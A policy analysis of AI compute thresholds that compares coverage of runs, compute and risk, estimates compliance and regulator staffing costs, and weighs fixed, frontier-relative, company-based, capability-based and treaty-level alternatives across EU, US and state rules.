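Coverage can mean the share of training runs above the threshold, the share of all training compute that those runs use, or the share of the total risk that they create. Epoch AI's data for 2023, which has 44 notable models with a compute estimate, shows how far apart these measures can be. The compute shares below come from the rule that runs no larger than a fraction m of the largest run together use a fraction m^k of all training compute, with k = 1.

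| Threshold (FLOP) | New models above it in 2023 | Share of runs | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 4 | 9% | 80% |
| 10^24 | 11 | 25% | 98% |
| 10^23 | 25 | 57% | 99.8% |

A few very large runs account for the gap. In Kumar and Manning's breakdown of the same year, runs within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra used 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, or 90% of the total. Runs 10 to 100 times smaller than Gemini Ultra used 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP (9%), and runs 100 to 1,000 times smaller used 1.36 × 10^24 FLOP (1%).

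Lawmakers care most about the share of risk that a threshold covers, which nobody can measure. It would equal the share of runs covered if every model were equally risky, and the share of compute covered if risk were proportional to compute. In an intermediate case, risk might be proportional to the square root of compute. With equally many runs in every order of magnitude of compute, the runs within a factor of ten of the largest would then create 68% of the risk while using 90% of the compute. A threshold that covers 99% of compute could therefore miss much more than 1% of the risk.

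### What each tenfold cut adds

A threshold set at a fraction m of the largest run covers 1 − m^k of the year's compute. The table pairs this share with the number of runs covered. For k = 1 and k = 0.5, the largest run uses 20% of the compute, as in the earlier examples. The lognormal is the earlier one with 100 runs. The steep power law has α = 1, with runs spread over five orders of magnitude and 12 of them within a factor of ten of the largest.

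| Shape | Within a factor of 10 of the largest | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform (k = 1) | 12 runs, 90% of compute | 23 runs, 99% | 35 runs, 99.9% |
| Lognormal | 10 runs, 68% | 38 runs, 95% | 76 runs, 99.7% |
| Power law, α = 0.5 (k = 0.5) | 11 runs, 68% | 45 runs, 90% | 153 runs, 97% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 12 runs, 20% | 132 runs, 40% | 1,332 runs, 60% |

If runs are log-uniform, moving from 90% to 99% of compute doubles the number of models covered, and moving from 99% to 99.9% increases it by only half, so a regulator could practicably be thorough. With k = 0.5, covering 90% takes 45 models, compared with 12 under a log-uniform distribution, and covering 99% takes about 495.

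Under the steep power law, compute is spread equally over the orders of magnitude of run size, so each tenfold cut in the threshold adds 20% of compute but ten times as many runs as the cut before it. No threshold could cover most of the compute without including too many runs to oversee. The recorded data rule out anything this steep near the top of the distribution, but they provide little evidence about the smallest models.

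### Costs per developer and per model

Some compliance costs arise once for each developer, such as writing a safety framework, securing the computers that store the models and setting up a way to report incidents. Others arise again for every model, such as testing it and documenting the results. For D developers and N models, the cost to the industry is roughly:

F × D + V × N

Here F is the cost per developer and V is the cost per model. A regulator has similar costs, because it needs staff who know each company and staff who examine each model. It also needs an office, which costs money even if no company is covered.

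In the six months before Epoch AI compiled its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, the number of models rose by 57% but the number of developers by only 9%. Lowering the threshold from 2 × 10^25 to 10^25 would have raised the number of models with a numerical compute estimate by almost the same proportion, but the number of developers by half. As time passes, a fixed threshold mostly brings in more models from companies that already have compliance staff, while lowering the threshold brings in companies that have to build compliance from nothing.

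### What compliance costs a developer

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's final code of practice. The closest substitute is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's stricter draft of the Act. The Future Society, a non-profit, was arguing for binding rules at the time, but it published its assumptions in enough detail for readers to check them.

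For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would work full-time on internal evaluations for three months. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthens this work by a third. Outside evaluators are paid separately, and documentation and quality management cost a flat €360,000.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
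|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in compute raises the cost of compliance only 1.7-fold, so the cost per model is nearly fixed. Per unit of compute, compliance costs about 58 times as much at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^26 FLOP.

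The low percentages in the last column depend on what The Future Society counted as investment. It included the full purchase price of the chips and a year of salaries, which total €234 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP. It argued that cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters, so leading developers had to buy their own chips, and that raising this capital was the real obstacle. But those chips can train other models afterward, and many developers now rent. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the computing for such a run costs about $7 million. Compliance would add roughly 15% to that, and at 10^24 FLOP, compliance would cost more than the computing.

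These estimates also leave out some costs that could matter more than salaries. They exclude the cost of protecting a model against theft, which the final Act requires for systemic-risk models, and the cost of delay. If a developer had to hold back a finished model during the roughly five months of evaluation assumed at 10^26 FLOP, the lost sales could easily exceed €1.4 million.

Even so, the figures are useful for comparing thresholds. The next table applies them to a year in which the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP, or 20% of the compute, with k = 1. Every run is priced at the lower end of its range.

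| Runs covered (FLOP) | Number | Compliance cost | Compute added | Cost per percentage point of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 11.5 | €16.3 million | 90% | €0.2 million |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 11.5 | €11.3 million | 9% | €1.3 million |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 11.5 | €9.5 million | 0.9% | €10.5 million |

With each step down, an extra percentage point of coverage costs seven or eight times as much. The cost per point depends mainly on the size of the models and hardly at all on the shape of the distribution, but the shape does affect the total cost. With k = 0.5, the lowest range would contain 108 runs and cost €89 million to cover.

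That is still about 0.2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026. For the industry as a whole, cost is a weak argument against a lower threshold, though it is a stronger one for the individual companies that the lower threshold would newly cover.

Two much larger figures often come up in this debate. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that the AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000. Both figures are for AI systems, meaning products for particular uses, so they don't apply to developers of frontier models.

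### The American reporting proposal

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required developers to report large training runs every quarter. According to the text in the Federal Register (2024), two things would have triggered it:

- carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months
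- acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal connections

A cluster of that speed would need about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

After each report, the bureau would have sent the company questions about its training plans, its protection against theft, who held the finished model and how the model had performed in safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer. After reporting a large run or cluster, it would also have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

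The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 well-resourced companies. The range was wide because the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the number depended largely on plans and clusters that outsiders could not see. The bureau estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year in total for all companies and gave no cost in dollars.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this total by 15 companies and gets 333 hours per company. A Californian cost assessment that Rinehart also discusses uses a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers. At that wage, the hours would cost about $34,000 per company and $500,000 for all 15. If only five companies had reported, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each.

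Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, 17 to 24 times the figure above. Official estimates of paperwork deserve some scepticism. Rinehart cites a government watchdog's 2018 review of 200 such estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

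The rule never took effect. It was meant to carry out an October 2023 executive order that is no longer in force, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. In January 2024, the bureau had already sent a mandatory survey to companies it identified as likely developers, so the government collected this information at least once.

### Estimates for the state laws

Official analyses of California's SB 53 estimate the state's costs but not the developers'. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the lawyers' wage, the first year would cost $108,000 to $283,000.

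This is weak evidence. Rinehart, who calls all such estimates "heroic", used the same method on the Commerce Department's rule and got answers from 280 to 1,140 hours for one company. The June 2025 bill also required regular outside audits and five years of record-keeping, whereas the final act follows California's lighter model.

Leading developers may face few new costs. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of SB 53 quotes a letter in which Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A newcomer without a safety framework would have to pay to develop one from scratch.

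Each new law also raises the cost per developer, even if it covers the same companies as the last one. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Large developers must also tell New York who owns them and renew that statement every two years. Developers can use the same safety framework in both states because New York copied California's wording.

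### How many staff regulators have

In August 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce an earlier version of SB 53. That is one or two people for each of the four to seven developers covered. The final version gave most of this work to the Office of Emergency Services, at a cost the California Legislature estimated in the low millions of dollars a year. These sums are small because the law requires developers to explain how they manage risks but does not require the state to test their models.

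The EU has given its AI Office a bigger job. The office has more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together have 71 people, and that the European Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027.

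That may not be enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Hiring is also a constraint. When the office had about 125 staff, it still lacked a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

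### A staffing budget for 15, 80 and 165 models

Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for 2028 give three possible workloads for oversight. About 15 new models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest run. By the end of that year, about 80 models in total would exceed 10^26 FLOP and 165 would exceed 10^25.

To turn these into staff numbers, the budget below makes two assumptions, which are illustrative and not based on any regulator's experience:

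- Examining a model takes five people three months, the same effort that The Future Society assumed for a developer's internal evaluation. That is 1.25 staff-years.
- Each developer needs one full-time member of staff, at the low end of California's ratio.

The number of developers comes from the earlier formula, which gives 7–10 developers for 15 models, 14–22 for 80 and 16–35 for 165.

| Models covered | Total | Staff to examine all of them every year | New in 2028 | Staff to examine only the new ones |
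|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run | 15 | 26–29 | 15 | 26–29 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 80 | 114–122 | 34 | 57–64 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 223–241 | 48 | 76–95 |

If each post costs about $250,000, as in California, examining every model each year would cost around $7 million for 15 models, $30 million for 80 and $58 million for 165. Under the same assumptions, the 71 people in the AI Office's two units could examine about 45 models a year if they did nothing else. With the posts planned for 2027, they could examine about 75, and the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommends could examine about 110.

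The EU could therefore just about examine every new model above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 if runs are close to log-uniform, but not if smaller models are more common than that. With k between 0.5 and 0.7, Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2028 rises to 359 models, about 160 of them new that year. Examining only the new ones would take 219 to 258 people.

Examining smaller models less thoroughly saves far more staff than moving the threshold slightly. If the regulator fully examined the 15 largest of the 165 models and one person spent two weeks on each of the other 150, it would need about 41 to 59 staff, compared with well over 200 to examine all of them fully. The compute threshold would then serve as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler intended. However, two weeks may be too short to notice that a smaller model is dangerous.

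Software could also reduce the work per model. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that no amount of manual effort could keep future AI systems compliant at the speed and scale needed, and that developers will have to automate the checks. If automation halved the effort per model, examining all 165 models would take about 120 to 138 people. Automation would not reduce the work of getting to know each company.

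### Small developers

Compliance costs are nearly fixed, so they weigh most on the smallest companies. The Future Society estimates that compliance takes up a 19 times larger share of investment at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^26. It still recommended strict rules from 10^24 upward and was confident that they would not hold back innovation. At the time, it knew of only six companies with models that large. Epoch AI's latest counts suggest that well over a hundred models have now passed 10^24 FLOP, many of them from companies with much less money than those six.

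In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a threshold a hundred times higher and expected no small business to fall under its rule. That expectation is reasonable, because renting the computing for one run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, and a company in that industry could have at most $47 million in annual revenue to count as small.

California added a revenue test to its compute threshold and raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million late in the process. Anthropic supported sparing smaller companies, arguing that they are less likely to develop powerful models.

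The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the law should be based on the model's risk, not the developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small company with an influential model, and to the governor's own expert group, which had called thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable." The experts also warned that such thresholds can cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. Aramco would be an example if the compute threshold were lower.

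The trade groups have the stronger argument at 10^26 FLOP, because a company that can afford such a run can afford to comply. A compliance bill of €1.4 million would be about 1% of what the start-up Reflection AI pays each month to rent computing. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company financed by investors can pay. California's exemption is also only partial, since smaller developers still have the basic duties.

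Relief matters more at lower thresholds, where the EU mostly provides it through lighter duties. The code of practice gives providers a standard form to make documentation easier, as the think tank interface explains. The 2026 AI Omnibus proposal, as summarised by the Council of the EU, went further by extending simpler documentation and more lenient penalties from small firms to somewhat larger ones.

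Lighter duties can make broad coverage cheap. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that documenting a high-risk AI system would cost €20,000 to €30,000. If documenting a general-purpose model cost €30,000, 200 providers with one model each would pay €6 million in total, about as much as the full set of evaluations for four models at 10^26 FLOP. The copyright policy and training summary would add to this, but the total would still be small for a tier of up to 200 companies.

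## Why a fixed threshold drifts, and the alternatives

The models just above a fixed compute threshold change every year. A run of 10^25 FLOP was a fifth the size of the largest run in 2023 and is about a hundredth the size of the largest now, so a threshold set there covers many models far behind the frontier. This is a reason to raise it. But better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to leave the threshold alone or lower it.

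### How much compute the same capability needs

Researchers call these improvements algorithmic progress. They include better model designs, cleaner training data and more efficient training methods. Estimates cited in 2025 ranged from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so the compute needed for a given capability halves every 14 months at the slow rate and every five months at the fast one. If progress is a-fold a year, matching a 10^25 FLOP run after t years takes:

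10^25 / a^t

The table applies this to a model trained in 2023, whose computing would have cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute for the same capability in 2026 (FLOP) | Cost at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | $1.2 million |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | $260,000 |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10^22 | $47,000 |

A regulator would have had to cut the threshold to somewhere between 6.7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to keep covering the same capability, but raise it to 2 × 10^26 FLOP to keep covering runs at least a fifth the size of the largest. After three years, the two thresholds are at least 100 times apart.

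The thresholds also cover very different numbers of runs. If the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP and 20% of the year's compute, the higher threshold covers six to eight new runs a year. The lower ones cover 32 to 48 if run sizes are log-uniform, and 116 to about 600 if k is 0.5.

The fastest rate probably exaggerates what small runs can do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs more than small ones. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. If real methods behave this way, progress measured on the largest runs can't be applied directly to runs a hundred times smaller.

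The capabilities that worry regulators most appear first in the largest training runs, and then take less compute to reproduce over time. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov suggested in the thread that backslashN started, developers could match it at the rates above with 10^26 FLOP after eight to 22 months, and with 10^25 FLOP after two to six years. The threefold gain that Nesov attributes to 2026 methods would already cut the compute needed to 10^26 FLOP. Equally capable models would therefore fall below a 10^26 threshold very soon, and below a 10^25 threshold after a few years.

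### What training compute leaves out

Training compute also doesn't capture capability that developers add in other ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. California and the EU count reinforcement learning toward their thresholds, but this helps only if the extra capability takes a lot of extra compute, and for a time it took very little.

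A model's training total excludes the compute it uses to answer questions. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer or try a problem many times without raising that total.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating its training run. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 gained some of its abilities through distillation from the larger Mythos 5. The AI Act's recitals include the compute used to generate synthetic training data in a model's total, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. A company can also distil a competitor's model without permission, and Anthropic (2026) wants governments to set up channels for developers to report such attempts.

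Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, create a further gap. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models, and some, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Once such a model is released, other companies can fine-tune it with little compute, and no regulator can recall the copies.

### Hooker's criticism

The best-known case against compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker (2024). Hooker calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." She writes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, already occur in models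 far below either threshold. The rules also define FLOP too loosely, which leaves loopholes.

Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because a model with few parameters can still come from a large training run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND estimate. That is more than twice the compute used for GPT-3, which has 22 times as many parameters. Small models have improved partly because developers now train them for much longer, and the extra training counts toward a compute threshold.

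The usual reply to Hooker, which Kumar and Manning repeat from Heim and Koessler, is that compute only has to work as a first filter. This works well for harmless models above the threshold, since closer examination can clear them. But dangerous models below it go unexamined unless the law gives officials another way to reach them, such as the EU's power of designation.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Hooker's argument more strongly for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^25. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. This has probably happened with Anthropic's own models, since most of those it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who attributes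 a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to compute efficiency.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP still seems to catch the leading models, since at least five of Sexton's seven models very likely exceeded it. Its main failing is that it also covers a growing number of much weaker models.

Hooker suggests replacing the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and replacing compute alone with an index of several measures. A percentile would adjust automatically, but its effect depends on which models the regulator counts. The top 10% of the 44 notable models with compute estimates in 2023 is about four models. Epoch AI's count of models known or suspected to be above 10^23 FLOP has recently grown by about 130 a year, and the top 10% of those is about 13. If the regulator counted every small model on Hugging Face, the same percentile could cover thousands.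 Companies could even take their own large models out of the top group by releasing fewer small ones, or bring other companies' models into it by releasing more.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A regulator using a frontier-relative threshold doesn't need to count small models. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator who looks up the largest existing model every three months. Extra requirements would then apply to any new model in the next three months that used at least a tenth as much compute as that largest model.

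They forecast that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The log-uniform formula gives almost the same result. For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, M/T is always 10, so the annual count is:

ln(10) / s = 2.303 / 0.158 = 14.6

Here 0.158 is the median largest-run share in their forecast. The formula also reproduces their forecasts for narrower and wider thresholds.

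| Threshold: within this factor of the largest run | Formula | Kumar and Manning's yearly medians, 2025–2028 | Recorded, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 7.3 | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| 10 | 14.6 | 14–16 | 7–19 |
| 32 | 21.9 | 20–24 | 11–27 |

The formula no longer includes the size of the largest run, so the count does not drift as runs grow, provided that the shape of the distribution and the largest run's share stay the same. As shown earlier, a largest-run share of 5% gives ten times as many runs as a share of 50%. The forecast's 90% intervals range from 6 to 35 models.

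A regulator could tolerate such swings, since even 35 models a year is far fewer than the 165 that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The bigger difficulty is that one company's run can change the duties of all the others. xAI's release of Grok-3 in February 2025 would have raised a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. All 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had a model above the old threshold, but only five had one above the new threshold. The other seven could have trained another model of the same size without any extra duties, although their own work had not changed.

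The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run. Public estimates are too uncertain, so leading developers would have to report their compute confidentially. Smaller companies would then need to know the threshold well before they start training, whereas a fixed threshold lets them plan years ahead.

The most serious objection to a relative threshold is that it can exempt models that are dangerous in absolute terms but lag behind the leader. If the largest run keeps growing at the usual rate, a threshold set at a tenth of its compute will exceed today's largest run after 18 months. A company could then train a model with as much compute as GPT-6 Astra and face no frontier duties. After 18 months of algorithmic progress, that model would match one trained today with 2.4 to 12 times Astra's compute, so it could be more capable than any model regulators now worry about.

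Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Position could matter for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the strongest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them. It matters less for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one stays dangerous when a better model appears, unless vaccines, screening and other defences improve at the same pace. A purely relative threshold therefore works best for deciding which models get the most thorough examination, with lighter duties for the rest.

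### Triggers based on the company

Another approach is to regulate the largest AI developers as companies, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this "entity-based" regulation in a 2025 proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Some of the risks they had in mind, such as model theft or unsafe internal use, depend on how the whole company operates. A spending trigger also covers a company that improves its models without a larger training run.

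Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines this approach with a compute threshold. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The combined test would cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei, which were on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, probably have enough AI revenue or spending too. Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Meituan, Microsoft and Amazon are probably large enough to be covered if they have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The test would therefore cover between five and about 14 developers, compared with the 12 to 21 that have probably trained such a model.

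The spending test also closes a gap in California's law. Reflection AI pays $1.8 billion a year to rent computing. If it used that computing for research and development, it would exceed Anthropic's limit even with no revenue.

Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the compute part of Anthropic's plans. He warned that a draft bill by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November, he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

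The factor of 100 is consistent with the estimate for Astra. Renting the compute for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only a few million dollars, so many start-ups could afford one. But few of them spend $1 billion a year on research or earn $500 million from AI. Sacks' warning would be justified for a law that relied on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone, but much less so for one that also applied the financial tests in Anthropic's June framework.

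A discussion draft from members of Congress, the Great American AI Act, would also add a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call reports that the threshold for large frontier developers is $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Unlike Anthropic's test, this one would count revenue from any business, so it is a weaker measure of how much AI work a company does.

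Financial thresholds drift as well. A $1 billion threshold could easily have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it spent $433 million on computing but was already a leading developer. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending about $10 billion every three months. A threshold set well below the leaders' spending today will cover more companies as AI spending spreads. Financial thresholds can also miss a small company that makes a dangerous model cheaply, especially by distilling someone else's.

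*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes going further and overseeing all of a company's compute. AI companies would regularly disclose how much they use for serving customers, capabilities research, safety research and other purposes, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one illustrative disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of the total. Larsen and Dean would then limit how much compute a company may use for capabilities research, and they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year.

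A company could not avoid the disclosures by splitting a training run into smaller ones or moving work into post-training, because the disclosures cover everything its chips do. They would also be practical for a small group of developers, since five probably use between a third and a half of the world's AI compute. They would be much harder to extend to hundreds of small companies that rent chips from several clouds.

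### Triggers based on capability

Testing a model's abilities comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but a capability threshold cannot determine which of the thousands of models must be tested in the first place. Most proposals therefore keep a compute threshold for that purpose. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that independent testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compared this to how aviation authorities certify aircraft. Anthropic's framework adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute.

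In November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined broader legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside AI companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole

One of the speed limits would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This rule would compare a company's new model with its last, so it would not cover more companies just because training runs elsewhere grew. It would probably affect only the few developers whose AI already does much of their research. Lawmakers would still have to define "much stronger", and developers would have a reason to release many small improvements instead of one large one.

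OpenAI and Anthropic have both discussed pre-training loss, often expressed as perplexity, as a measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is a better guide to a model's ability than compute alone because it also reflects better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

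Like training compute, loss fails to account for reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 would have looked almost identical by this measure. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that limits on loss would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. It lists four difficulties that Pachocki had already raised: companies measure loss differently, the number does not correspond to a specific danger, it leaves out progress after pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go. The paper adds that developers could game the limit, for example by building a very capable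 model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it seem less capable than it is.

Small errors in measuring loss would also matter a great deal. The 2020 scaling law implies that compute is proportional to loss raised to the power of −20, so a 2% error in loss is equivalent to an error of about 50% in compute, and a 5% error to a factor of 2.7. A company comparing its own models can keep its test text the same. But a law that sorted dozens of companies by loss would need one secret set of test text and a way to run it on everyone's unfinished models.

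Some tests apply only after a developer is covered. The leaked October version of Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A narrow test like this protects companies from arbitrary decisions but doesn't reduce the number of models officials have to monitor.

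### Regular revision by an agency

An agency can also keep a simple compute threshold and change it regularly. Anthropic's framework calls for a government agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with input from industry, academia and civil society, and with safeguards against too much discretion.

Revising the threshold once a year is often enough to control the number of models it covers. Suppose an agency sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, which takes 15.8% of the year's compute, and the largest run then grows 4.6-fold a year. If run sizes are log-uniform, the threshold covers about 15 new runs a year at first. Without a revision, that number rises to 24 after one year, 34 after two and 44 after three.

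Unlike an automatic formula, an agency can weigh both pressures. It could raise the threshold if most of the newly covered models were harmless, or leave it alone if smaller models had become dangerous. Developers would know the threshold for the coming year, and one company's record-breaking run would not immediately exempt its competitors from oversight.

The weakness is that officials may not act in time. The EU's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP and under review, although the largest training run has grown about 20-fold since 2023. Officials also need information about models below the threshold to know whether to lower it. The EU's lower tier can provide some of this, because it already requires providers to document models trained with much less compute, but California has no equivalent tier.

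### Treaties with much lower limits

Some proposed treaties would set limits far below those in any current law, because they are meant to stop developers from building dangerous AI at all. A 2025 draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and place those between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. At the rates of algorithmic progress above, developers would need four to 12 years to match one of today's 10^27 FLOP models with 10^24 FLOP. The low limit would provide that delay, but it falls in the part of the distribution where the shape most affects how many developers oversight must cover.

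The table shows how many runs a year exceed each limit if the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP. It uses the same four shapes as the comparison of coverage and cost. The last two columns assume that each developer carries out between one and 2.8 of these runs.

| Shape | Runs above 10^25 | Above 10^24 | Above 10^23 | Above 10^22 | Developers above 10^24 | Developers above 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
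| Log-uniform | 23 | 35 | 46 | 58 | 12–35 | 21–58 |
| Lognormal, 100 runs | 38 | 76 | 95 | 100 | 27–76 | 36–100 |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 45 | 153 | 495 | 1,580 | 55–153 | 560–1,580 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 132 | 1,330 | 13,300 | 133,000 | 480–1,330 | 48,000–133,000 |

If runs are log-uniform, lowering the threshold from the EU's level to 10^22 FLOP adds only 35 runs a year. With α = 0.5 it adds more than 1,500, and with α = 1 it adds more than 130,000.

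The log-uniform count of 46 and the lognormal count of 95 at 10^23 FLOP look too small, because Epoch AI's records above that level have grown by about 130 models a year. Some of the additions may be older models or fine-tuned versions, but Epoch also misses many models of this size. A power law with α somewhat below 0.5 would fit better, so a treaty that monitored every run above 10^22 FLOP would probably have to cover at least hundreds of organisations, and possibly more than a thousand.

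Far more organisations could break the rules than currently train models of this size. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 H100 chips for 100 days and costs around $700,000 at 2024 prices. If computing capacity follows Zipf's law, as in the earlier estimate, roughly 6,000 organisations have that many chips. A run of 10^22 FLOP needs only three H100s for 100 days and costs about $7,000, which many university departments could afford.

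A ban on large runs would also change the distribution, because developers would still have their chips and might use them for many runs just below the limit. At 40% utilisation, the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year. Today's number of small runs is therefore a poor forecast of how many a treaty organisation would have to monitor.

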